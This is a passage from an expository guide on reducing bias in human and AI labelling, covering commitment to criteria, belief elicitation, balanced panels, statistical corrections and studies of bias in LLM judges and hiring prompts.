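The original finding of discrimination has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues reran the police-chief study with a larger sample. This time, men favoured the female candidates, women had no consistent preference, and the hiring criteria did not shift overall towards either sex. Tierney and colleagues suspect that some participants had taken part in similar studies and wanted to avoid appearing sexist. They did not rerun the commitment experiment, so their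 results don't show that commitment fails, but a remedy for bias is hard to test when the bias does not appear.

They also describe a stronger test of commitment, which Ebersole ran in 2019. People evaluated research on whether home care or day care is better for children. One study had assigned children at random and another had used statistical matching. Participants tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their existing beliefs, unless they had to say which method was sounder before they saw the results. The sample was large, and Ebersole had registered the prediction in advance. However, the bias came from participants' own beliefs, not from a cue such as an author's name.

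Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, measured both bias and accuracy. They tested 30 interventions submitted by researchers, using an honour-society task like the one Axt and colleagues had used. Participants accepted or rejected 64 applicants based on four qualifications, and each application also included a photograph. Half the applicants were better qualified by design, so each decision could be scored as right or wrong. Bias was how much lower a standard participants applied to attractive applicants.

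The table shows results from the second round, with roughly 400 paid participants per row. The bias is on a standardised scale.

| What participants did first | Correct decisions | Bias towards attractive applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 67.8% | 0.12 |
| Estimated the average applicant, then wrote their own rule | 67.4% | 0.04 |
| Saw the range of scores, then set their own thresholds | 66.7% | 0.10 |
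| Wrote a rule based on one qualification | 65.0% | 0.06 |
| Learned a rule that the researchers supplied | 80.3% | 0.02 |

Writing a rule around the average applicant reduced bias in both rounds. In the second, it cut the bias by about two-thirds and did not measurably affect accuracy. Setting thresholds from the range reduced bias in the first round but not in the second. Relying on one qualification reduced bias both times, but participants made more mistakes in the second round, presumably because they were ignoring three-quarters of the evidence. In another version, tested only in the first round, participants set a minimum for each qualification, and neither bias nor accuracy changed significantly.

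The supplied rule did best on both measures. The rule was to accept anyone who met two of three conditions: a science grade average above 3.3, excellent recommendation letters and an interview score above 80. Participants also practised on three applicants with feedback, which may explain part of the result. Roy and colleagues report that the benefits of this rule and the rule based on averages carried over to bias by political party, and to people with hiring experience.

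A rater who commits to a personal rule can no longer change it to suit a favoured author, but different raters may commit to different rules, some of them poor. This is a reason for a labelling project to write the criteria centrally. Coding rules set the criteria for everyone in advance, so raters need to record only which criterion they applied.

### Reasons that only defend the verdict

A rater who has already chosen a label can usually think of a reason for it, and people have poor insight into what influenced them. An explanation written afterwards may therefore be sincere and persuasive but unrelated to how the rater decided. It could do harm if a project manager takes a fluent explanation as a sign of a fair judgement.

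Asking for the reason before the score solves only part of this problem. Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that justifications for biased choices also arose naturally while people were still evaluating the candidates. A rater who has seen the author's name may be building a case for one label before typing anything. Raters therefore need to give their reasons, or at least set their criteria, before they see the cue. This explains why commitment can work where an ordinary explanation doesn't. Participants in Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment committed to their criteria before they knew whom those criteria would favour.

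Expecting to explain a decision might still improve it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgements to others. They concluded that it encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn about it before forming an opinion, don't know what the audience thinks, and believe the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about both the accuracy of their judgement and how they reached it. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and those who learn they are accountable only after committing themselves tend to defend their decision.

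Asking for reasons doesn't always reduce bias, even when raters know beforehand that they'll have to give them. In Roy and colleagues' contest, 406 participants were told before the task that they would have to explain one randomly chosen decision. They were right 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% in the control group, and their bias was 0.09 instead of 0.10. Neither difference was significant. Accountability was light, because participants had to explain only one of 64 decisions, and to an anonymous researcher. They may also have lacked a good method for weighing the qualifications. The intervention's designer cites Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion, from a review, that accountability helps when people haven't been thinking critically enough, provided that they don't need training in how to decide.

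A project that wants to hold raters accountable should tell them at the start that a reviewer who knows the coding rules will ask how they applied those rules to some of the items. If the reviewer instead checked how many items they approved from each group, raters would have a reason to favour whichever group they thought the project wanted to help.

### Exchanging arguments

Other raters can also review written reasons. In a third version of their experiment, McDonnell and colleagues showed workers a first worker's answer and supporting excerpt, and asked them to confirm or change the answer. Accuracy was 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four. The paper also reports that review corrected 82% of the initial errors and introduced none, but these figures match the combined verdict of four reviewers, not the work of one. Reviewing took an experienced worker about 26 seconds.

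Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) built MicroTalk, a workflow in which some workers justify their answers and others reconsider theirs after reading an argument for the opposite view. It improved individual workers' accuracy on a difficult language task. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) then built Cicero, in which two workers who disagree discuss the item in real time. When workers identified how a person and a place in a sentence were related, Cicero raised their average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the earlier approach.

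Raters who argue about an answer can correct a mistake that a majority vote would keep. If four of five raters misread a harmless dialect phrase as an insult, the fifth can explain it to the others. But if all five make the same mistake, nobody objects. Raters may also follow each other. Draws, Rieger and colleagues cite evidence in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* that seeing other workers' judgements can influence a worker's own, so each rater should record a first answer alone. The main results of MicroTalk and Cicero concern accuracy on questions with known answers, and they don't show what happens to a bias that most raters share.

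### Reasons in preference data for AI

Companies train chatbots partly on preference data, in which raters compare two AI responses to the same request and choose the better one. Some datasets include the raters' written reasons along with their scores. One is Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, which has more than 40,000 comparisons. Other people can use the reasons to check a surprising preference, and developers can use them as training material.

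Asking raters for written reasons doesn't make their preferences less biased. Raters may prefer a longer or more confident response even if it is no more helpful, and they can easily justify choosing a long one by writing "Response 2 is more thorough." Showing that written reasons reduce this bias would take an experiment in which only some raters write them and the paired responses differ only in padding. HelpSteer3-Preference collected data but did not run such an experiment. This gap is typical of crowdsourcing research. Draws and colleagues reviewed studies from a leading conference between 2018 and 2020 and found that most were open to cognitive biases but few assessed or reported them.

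### The same essay on two forms

Suppose the charity's raters score scholarship essays from 1 to 5 for the quality of the argument, under these invented rules:

- **1:** a claim without a reason
- **2:** a reason without evidence
- **3:** a reason with relevant evidence
- **4:** the same, plus a reply to an objection
- **5:** the same, with evidence for the reply

One applicant writes: "School should start at ten cos teenagers are knackered. My cousin's school done it and attendance went from 88 to 93 percent. Buses would cost more, but we could share them with the college."

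On a form with a score and a free comment, a rater might enter "2" and then "Not very well thought through, and the writing lets it down." Most of this comment would fit almost any low score, so a reviewer can't tell which rule the rater applied. But the last few words are useful because they show that the rater marked the essay down for its language, which the rules don't mention.

On the second form, raters enter the evidence, then the criterion, then the score. The software shows each box only after the rater has filled in the previous one.

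| Box | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence for the main claim | "attendance went from 88 to 93 percent" |
| Reply to an objection | "we could share them with the college" |
| Evidence for that reply | None |
| Criterion that fits | Level 4 |
| Score | 4 |

The dialect is still visible, and a rater who dislikes it could enter "None" in the first box and give the essay a 2. But that rater would have to overlook a specific sentence, and a reviewer could find that sentence in seconds. Separate boxes for the evidence and the reply also make raters look for strengths they might not have expected. The form works less well against a rater who copies the attendance figures and then dismisses them as irrelevant, so the rules would need examples of what counts as relevant.

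None of the experiments above compared these two forms, so the charity should test whether the penalty for dialect is smaller on the second. It could randomly assign each rater to one form, and randomly show each essay in dialect or in standard English, after checking that both versions make the same argument. It should also compare how long raters take on each form. If the boxes add a minute per rating, 1,000 essays with three raters each will take another 50 hours.

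## Choosing the raters, the question and the way answers are combined

A rater who attends the training, follows clear rules and completes the whole form can still favour one party. A project can allow for this by asking raters a different question, choosing raters whose biases offset each other, or estimating the biases and subtracting them.

### Asking what other people would say

Belief elicitation means asking raters how other people would label an item instead of how they would label it themselves. Hube and colleagues tried a similar request alongside their reminders. *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) tested it on its own with 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans. Participants read a definition of an argument, then rated statements on controversial topics, such as gun control, on a slider from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely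 an argument). They then marked the range in which they expected the average answer of about 1,000 people, half from each party, to fall. The researchers took the midpoint of this range as the participant's belief.

The table gives median answers from the first experiment, which had 1,260 participants.

| Statements | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a Democratic position | Own judgement | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
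| Favouring a Democratic position | Others' judgement | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Favouring a Republican position | Own judgement | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Favouring a Republican position | Others' judgement | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The gaps between the parties' means shrank less, but still greatly, from 0.10 and 0.12 to 0.03 each. A second experiment with 330 people also found smaller gaps in beliefs than in judgements. Half the participants in the first experiment could earn a bonus if their range contained the true average, and the bonus was larger for a narrower range. The offer had no noteworthy effect on their answers, so a project can probably do without it.

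Beliefs can converge because raters from both parties are estimating the same number. Suppose Democrats' own answers average 0.8 and Republicans' average 0.6. A rater from either party who knew this would estimate an average of 0.7 for a group split evenly between the parties, whatever their own opinion of the statement.

Participants in the second experiment estimated each party's answers separately and gave clearly different estimates for the two, so they weren't just choosing the middle of the scale, which could also make raters agree when they had no idea.

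Participants' estimates exaggerated the divide between the parties, and a shared stereotype can bring the two parties' answers together just as well as shared knowledge can. If everyone wrongly thinks that Republicans average 0.3, both parties will answer 0.55 and agree on a number that is 0.15 too low. Participants made a similar error with the Democratic statements, expecting Republicans to reject them more than Republicans actually did. In the first experiment, people's own judgements of these statements averaged 0.67, while their beliefs about others' judgements averaged 0.58.

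The labels therefore probably did not become more correct. Jakobsen and colleagues chose only statements that they thought met the definition of an argument, so a rater who applied that definition as they did should have answered close to 1. By that standard, asking for beliefs made the labels worse for the Democratic statements and hardly changed them for the Republican ones.

With few raters, beliefs were more useful than judgements because they varied only about half as much from person to person. The researchers drew random samples of 1 to 50 participants and compared each sample's average belief and average judgement with the average judgement of everyone in the study. The average belief was closer when there were fewer than 19 raters per statement, or up to 40 if all the raters belonged to one party. Most projects use one to five raters.

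A small calculation shows why the advantage disappears in larger samples. Suppose judgements have a standard deviation of 0.35 and no overall error, while beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.18 but are off by 0.07 on average. With n raters, the typical errors are

judgements: √(0.35² ÷ n)

beliefs: √(0.07² + 0.18² ÷ n)

With five raters, the error is 0.16 for judgements and 0.11 for beliefs, so beliefs are better, but with 50 raters judgements are better, because their error falls to 0.05 while that of beliefs falls only to 0.07. If the raters all come from one party, the judgements also have a constant error, so it takes more raters for them to become more accurate than beliefs.

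Stereotypes caused more error in a study of offensive comments. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) asked Democrats, Republicans and Independents whether comments on American cable news videos offended them, and whether they would offend supporters of the other parties. On comments about abortion, Republicans and Independents largely agreed on what would offend Democrats, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the kappa between those predictions and what Democrats actually found offensive was −0.05 for Republicans and 0.00 for Independents. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all items get the same label, but the contrast is still a good reason not to assume that raters who agree about another group's views know what those views are.

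Belief elicitation has other limits. Participants in the 2024 experiments always gave their own judgement first, so it is unclear how they would have answered if asked only about others. A pilot study had already found a party gap on the four statements analysed. A labelling project that uses the method has to know which groups matter and name them in the question. The method can't remove a bias that most people share. A coder who isn't influenced by the Greens' name but expects other coders to be would add the others' bias to the label.

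### Balancing the panel

Organisers who want raters' own judgements can still choose which raters to ask. In a Mechanical Turk pilot by Weerasooriya and colleagues, 66% of the raters were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. Suppose a politician's name raises Democrats' scores by 0.3 points, lowers Republicans' scores by 0.3 and doesn't affect Independents' scores. Suppose also that all three groups score posts in a certain dialect 0.3 points lower.

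| Panel | Bias from the name | Bias from the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's mix | +0.13 | −0.30 |
| One-third from each group | 0 | −0.30 |
| Republicans only | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Balancing the panel removes the bias from the name but does nothing about the dialect, because no group leans the other way.

Drawing equal numbers of raters from two groups cancels their biases only if those biases are opposite and equal in size. If the name raises scores by 0.4 points in one group and lowers them by 0.1 in the other, an evenly split panel still scores 0.15 points too high on average. Cancelling that bias would take four raters from the second group for every one from the first. A matched-cue test within each group would show how large the two biases are.

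The panel also has to be balanced for each item. If a project draws six raters at random from an evenly split pool, only 31% of items will get exactly three from each side. For their main study, Weerasooriya and colleagues therefore reserved at least six places per comment for each political identity. A project that can't reserve places can average the scores within each group, then average the groups. This loses some precision. With eight raters from one group and two from the other, the result is about as noisy as an ordinary average of six or seven ratings.

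Having raters with different views interact doesn't necessarily make any of them less biased. Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, cite an experiment in which workers with different values interacted while doing the same task, and their bias did not fall. A balanced panel relies on opposing biases offsetting each other when the answers are combined, so its members can work alone.

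### Correcting for each rater's habits

The simplest correction gives a label less weight the more often the rater uses it. *Debiased Label Aggregation for Subjective Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Wallace, Cai and colleagues, 2022) weights each vote by how often the same rater chooses the opposite label. Suppose two raters who call 80% of comments abusive say that a comment is abusive, and a third, who calls 70% abusive, says that it isn't. The two votes for "abusive" count 0.2 each, or 0.4 together, and the vote against counts 0.7, so the comment is labelled not abusive.

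This corrects for a rater's overall severity but not for their reaction to a cue such as dialect. A rater who calls half of all comments abusive gets the same weights whether those comments are real attacks or harmless posts in dialect. Wallace and colleagues tested their labels by measuring how well a computer model could learn them. The model did better than with majority-vote labels, but incorrect labels can also be easy to learn.

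A project that has agreed scores for some items can correct separately for raters' severity and their bias. For example, three raters might score the charity's anchor essays, some in standard English and some in dialect, and then score a new essay in dialect.

| | Average error, standard English | Average error, dialect | Score for new essay | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
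| Rater 2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Rater 3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Average | | | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The first column of errors shows each rater's severity, and the difference between the two columns is the rater's bias. Rater 2 is strict with all essays and stricter with those in dialect, so the correction adds 0.9 points to this rater's scores for essays in dialect and 0.5 points to the rater's other scores.

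Estimates of an individual rater's bias are rough. If noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 and a rater has scored ten anchors of each kind, the standard error of the estimate is 0.31. Moving each estimate towards the panel's average usually improves it. If true biases average −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an estimate should keep only about 29% of its distance from that average. The estimate for rater 3 would then be about −0.39 instead of −0.6.

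### What nobody can estimate without right answers

Many projects have no agreed scores to check raters against. Comparing raters with each other, like comparing groups, then shows only how much their biases differ. Suppose one rater scores essays in dialect 0.2 points lower on average than the other essays, and a second rater scores them 0.6 points lower. The dialect essays may be 0.2 points worse, in which case the first rater is unbiased and the second has a bias of −0.4. Or the essays may be equally good, in which case the biases are −0.2 and −0.6.

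Collecting more labels won't show whether items with a cue score differently because raters are biased or because the items differ in quality. Adding a constant to every rater's bias toward the cue, and subtracting it from the quality of every item with the cue, leaves all the scores unchanged. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) makes the related point that estimating raters' error rates without known answers is especially hard when those rates depend on features of the item.

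The project therefore needs an assumption or more information. Its designers could assume that the average rater is unbiased, but that rules out in advance any bias the raters share. They could assume that items with and without the cue are equally good on average, which is safe in a matched-cue test. Or they could obtain the correct answers for some items.

Gemalmaz and Yin use a different assumption, that people favour statements close to their own politics. Their method applies to tasks where one label is a compliment, such as calling a statement factual instead of an opinion. The chance that a rater calls a statement factual is

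e^(−a × [(1 − p)(s − c)² + pz])

Here s and c are the political positions of the statement and the rater, from 0 to 1. z is 0 for a factual statement and 1 for an opinion. p ranges from 0 for a rater who considers only politics to 1 for one who considers only the truth, and a higher a makes all raters less willing to say "factual". With a at 2 and p at 0.5, a rater always labels a factual statement "factual" if it exactly matches their politics, but does so only 37% of the time if it comes from the opposite extreme. The computer alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters' habits until both stop changing.

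In a test with 110 workers and 12 statements about gun control, this method was more accurate than a majority vote and six other methods in almost every comparison. But with so few statements, one more correct answer raises accuracy by about eight percentage points. The workers' politics hardly predicted their mistakes, except on the most difficult statements. In simulations, the method helped most when raters were politically polarised and helped little when their values were similar. The simulated labels were generated with the same formula the method uses, which favoured it.

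Known answers make it possible to correct a bias that nearly all raters share. *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz, 2015) studied volunteers who classified galaxies from images. The majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the expert answer on 23% of the galaxies, partly because features such as a galaxy's size misled them. The researchers built a model that learns how such features affect people's errors. In one run, they gave it expert answers for half of 1,000 galaxies, and it classified 94% of the other half correctly, compared with 76% for the majority vote. The model beat other methods only when it had some expert answers to learn from, so a charity using it on essays would need to be sure its experts didn't share the bias.

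A simpler correction suits raters who tend to confirm whatever label the software proposes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a formula that amounts to

corrected share = (share who accept − d) ÷ (1 − d)

where d is the strength of the tendency to accept. If 70% of raters accept a label and d is 0.4, the corrected share is 50%. The project still has to find out d, for example by proposing some labels it knows to be wrong. It could also avoid the problem by not proposing a label.

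### Keeping the disagreement

In a descriptive project, a majority vote hides how divided the raters were. A comment that 55% of people find offensive and one that 95% find offensive both get the label "offensive". Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, cite evidence that majority labels can systematically under-represent minority raters. The alternative is to publish every label with an anonymous rater number and, where raters consent, their group. Users can then report the spread of opinion, compare groups or train a model to predict the whole distribution.

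In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), some raters drew on their lived experience when judging how harmful 30 items were. Their answers were more spread out than a control group's on 20 of the items, and agreement fell from 0.11 to 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. More disagreement would be a failure in a prescriptive project, but it is the intended result in a descriptive one.

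But more spread can also mean more noise. The paper argues against inattention as the cause, because these raters didn't write shorter reasons or spend less time on each item. Asking the same people again later is a more direct check. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences and gave reasons, then two months later judged everyone's labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. Differences between the judges accounted for slightly more variation than differences between the items, and some pairs of people accepted each other's reasoning more readily than others did. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence that individuals have stable readings of the items, rather than that each item has a single true label. Four people are too few to establish that, but a project can copy the design by having raters label the same items and return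 to some of them later.

Publishing all the labels doesn't make them unbiased. Even if the Austrian coders' individual answers were public, the party names would still have influenced those answers, and a user would need to know which coder saw which name to detect this influence.

### When the category is rare

Most raters make some of the same errors because of the mix of items they see. People who look for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage or a tumour on a scan, tend to miss it more often than they would if it were common. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects combined labels. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells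 on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. When 25% were cancerous, larger groups missed fewer than smaller ones.

Epping and colleagues attribute the misses to cognitive bias, but sensible reasoning by each rater could produce some of them. Suppose a cell's appearance is twice as likely in a cancerous cell as in a healthy one. If half of all cells are cancerous, the odds of cancer are 2 to 1, and the rater says yes. If only 10% are, the odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 18%, and the rater says no. Seven raters who reason this way all say no, so the vote is also no. But if they formed their impressions independently, combining those impressions would raise the odds to 128 to 9, a probability of 93%. The vote gives a different answer because each rater has already allowed for the rarity of cancer, so it is counted seven times instead of once.

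The second study was a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. Users received feedback on about a third of the images, which had known answers. The researchers randomly varied whether 20% or 50% of these were cancerous, while 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous in all conditions. They also varied whether users answered yes or no, or gave a probability, and then combined nine answers for each image.

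When raters answered yes or no and 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, the combined labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Balanced feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. Asking for probabilities also reduced misses with the 20% feedback, because a doubtful "40%" counts for more than a plain "no".

The lowest miss rate with unbalanced feedback came from recalibrating the probabilities, first for each user and then for the group. Recalibration uses the images with known answers to fit two numbers, α and β, in

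log-odds after = α × log-odds before + β

Before the group step, about three-quarters of the cells with an average probability between 29% and 43% were cancerous. With invented values of 2 for α and 2.2 for β, the group step raises an average of 36% to 74% and lowers an average of 5% to 2%. In the experiment, it reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Recalibrating only the individual users led to more misses than no recalibration. This fits the calculation above, in which seven well-calibrated answers of 18% average 18%, although together they imply 93%.

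The newspaper would have the same problem if only 2% of its comments were abusive. It could make half the comments it uses for feedback abusive, as long as it measures the raters' accuracy on a separate set with the normal 2%. However, the raters would then wrongly flag more harmless comments. Among 1,000 comments, 20 would be abusive. If the raters catch four more of those but wrongly flag another 5% of the 980 harmless ones, the newspaper removes 49 more harmless comments.

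## Reminders and other remedies when the rater is an AI model

Many projects now avoid the cost of extra human raters by using a large language model. The project sends the model a prompt containing the coding rules and an item, and the model returns a label. Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. Some judges read two answers and pick the better one. Others, called reward models, score each answer, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. If a model takes written instructions, a reminder to avoid bias is one more sentence in the prompt.

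### Which cues change a model's labels

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured 12 biases in 18 judges. They took pairs of answers from HelpSteer3-Preference, in which people had already chosen the better answer, and added cues that favoured the worse one. To test for authority bias, for example, they had a model add references to the worse answer and remove them from the better one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong.

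The share ranged from 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for judging. Length, attractive formatting and the order of the answers were among the most damaging cues. But the share also includes changes due to noise. Claude made 384 changes from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, while the corresponding figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 1,087 and 118.

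The demographic tests are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues put a statement such as "I am black" or "I am a woman" in front of the better answer. In the race test, one reward model then got 55% of its previously correct choices wrong. But such a statement is out of place in an answer about arithmetic, so a judge could mark the answer down for irrelevance. An equally irrelevant opening, such as "I am left-handed", would have made a useful comparison.

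Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the effect of formatting with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown with features such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of five judge models chose the formatted answer between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human raters chose it 57% of the time on average. Three models also favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

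Soumik found that order had almost no effect when the two answers were identical, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that it often changed the verdict. Both results can be right, because Soumik's judges could declare a tie, the obvious verdict on identical answers, and order may still matter when the answers differ. Several of the models Zhou and colleagues tested were also older or smaller.

### Party names again

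Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the Austrian party-name experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled all 200 statements ten times under each of the five conditions. The models processed each prompt without access to earlier ones, whereas a human coder who has read a statement under one party's name can't judge it afresh under another.

The table compares how party names affected the labels given by people and models. A positive coefficient means that the same statement received more positive labels with a party name than without one. The human figures differ slightly from those quoted earlier because this regression accounts for differences between statements in another way.

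| Party named | Ten human coders | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party | −0.80 | −2.77 |

The models' labels shifted in the same direction as people's for the Greens and the Freedom Party, but they also shifted for the two mainstream parties. This difference from the human labels is clear for the Social Democrats, but for the People's Party the human estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the models'.

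Whether the models were more biased overall is less certain. In an earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) calculated that the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points for people and 46 for models. But their regression measures a cue's effect relative to the noise in the labels, and they had set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so a shift of the same size looks larger in a model. A simpler calculation, which doesn't adjust for differences between statements, puts the models' increase at only 14 points.

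The researchers also tried reminding the models not to take the party into account. The party effects remained about as large, and the Greens' and Social Democrats' names raised labels slightly more than without the reminder.

The party names had no consistent effect on 200 other statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects. This suggests the names matter when the text a model learned from links a party to a clear position.

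### Reminders in hiring prompts

Several studies have tested reminders by asking models whether to interview a job applicant. This is a matched-cue test, because the résumé stays the same while the name changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used just over 100 real résumés for IT jobs and varied the names and pronouns to indicate a Black or white man or woman.

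The average racial gap in interview rates was no more than about two percentage points in any of the seven models when the prompt was short and generic and included a reminder. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta, the average gap rose to between 6 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to more than 11 for Mistral Small 24B. These gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones. There were also gaps in favour of women, but they were generally smaller. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

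Karvonen and Marks tried four reminders with each model. The table shows the racial gaps in the Meta test, in percentage points.

| Reminder | Average of seven models | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination is illegal | 7.7 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Don't favour or penalise any group, or we face legal trouble | 6.4 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Check your assessment for hidden assumptions | 7.0 | 0.4 | 14.9 |
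| A long statement on fairness, which notes that AI models may favour one group | 8.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 |

No wording worked best for every model. The first reminder did best with GPT-4o but left a 14-point gap with Mistral. The longest reminder, which comes closest to an informational one, left the largest average gap, but the averages differed only slightly.

These results show that bias remained despite the reminders, though the reminders may have reduced it. Every prompt in the realistic test included a reminder, so that test can't show whether the gaps would have been larger without one.

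The realistic prompts also made some models more selective, which can widen the gap even if the preference stays the same, because a model that accepts nearly everyone has few decisions for a preference to change. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the short prompt and 40% with the Meta prompt. Comparing odds reduces this problem. A Black applicant's odds of an interview with Mistral were about 1.2 times a white applicant's in the simple test and 1.6 times in the realistic one. The preference did grow, but the increase in the gap from 2 to more than 11 points overstates how much.

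Asking the model for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision helped only under some conditions. Gemini's average racial gap fell from 8.4 points to almost zero, but rose to 7.4 points when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of LLaMA 2, on 120 résumés from various industries. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most recommended lower pay for women. The researchers tried asking the models for reasons, giving them a statement about fairness, diversity and inclusion, and doing both. None of these reliably reduced the bias, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

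This is weaker evidence against reminders than it seems. Gerszberg and colleagues scored bias by the statistical significance of a difference rather than its size. With thousands of answers per model, a trivial difference can be highly significant, so a prompt could shrink the gap considerably and barely change the score. A model might also treat a request to uphold diversity as a reason to favour women, while a plain request to ignore gender would not give it that reason.

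### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried removing information about race and gender from inside the model. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people, did the same for texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction along which the model represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

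While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. For a single direction, the edit is

new activation = old activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

where "position" is how far along the direction the old activation lies. If the groups' averages are at −1 and 3, the midpoint is 1, and an activation at 2.6 moves back by 1.6. Everything the model represents in other directions stays the same.

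They tested this edit on four models whose internal workings outsiders can access. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points on average, even though they had found the directions in artificial examples and tested them on real résumés. Larger gaps remained with some individual reminders, including one of 5.4 points between men and women for Gemma-3 12B. The edit also raised that model's acceptance rate from 54% to 67% and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points. The other models' scores fell by about one point or less. A project that rents a model through an ordinary online service can't make this edit because it has no access to the activations.

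### What a blind copy would have answered

A project can also learn how a model would have answered without the cue by deleting the cue and asking again. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used these cue-free answers as the standard for judging reminders. They wrote eight versions of each of 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with one version for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They compared the answers to these 520 prompts with the answers to 65 versions that mentioned neither race nor gender.

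The table shows how far the answers were from the blind ones on average. The unit is the logarithm of the odds of "yes".

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Look only at a version without them, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

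Average differences between groups mostly shrank, although both models still favoured Black people after each of the first three instructions. But every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers. Part of this shift would count as a change in severity in the scoring model used for human raters. For example, Qwen answered "yes" more readily for everyone when told to ignore race and gender, so its answers could be more equal between groups and still further from the blind answers.

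The logarithmic scale also exaggerates the practical effect on decisions that were already nearly certain. A fall from 10 to 6 leaves the probability of "yes" above 99%, while an equal fall from 1 to −3 cuts it from 73% to 5%.

The bias in some answers reversed. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men of every race, but when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by a larger margin. Christian and Mazor chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often overcorrection happens.

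The researchers then gave the models a tool for sending a rewritten prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, which couldn't respond to a cue that the rewrite left out. The models rarely used the tool when told only not to discriminate, and GPT-4.1 used it for only 24% of prompts when told to ignore race and gender. A third of those rewritten prompts still contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, the models mostly followed it. A labelling project can avoid these steps by masking the cue before it sends the prompt to the model.

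### Warning a judge or making it check its verdict

The best results for reminders come from models that judge factual answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, with 500 items per bias. One prompt described the bias and warned the judge about it. In another procedure, called self-critique here, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for the named bias and decided again.

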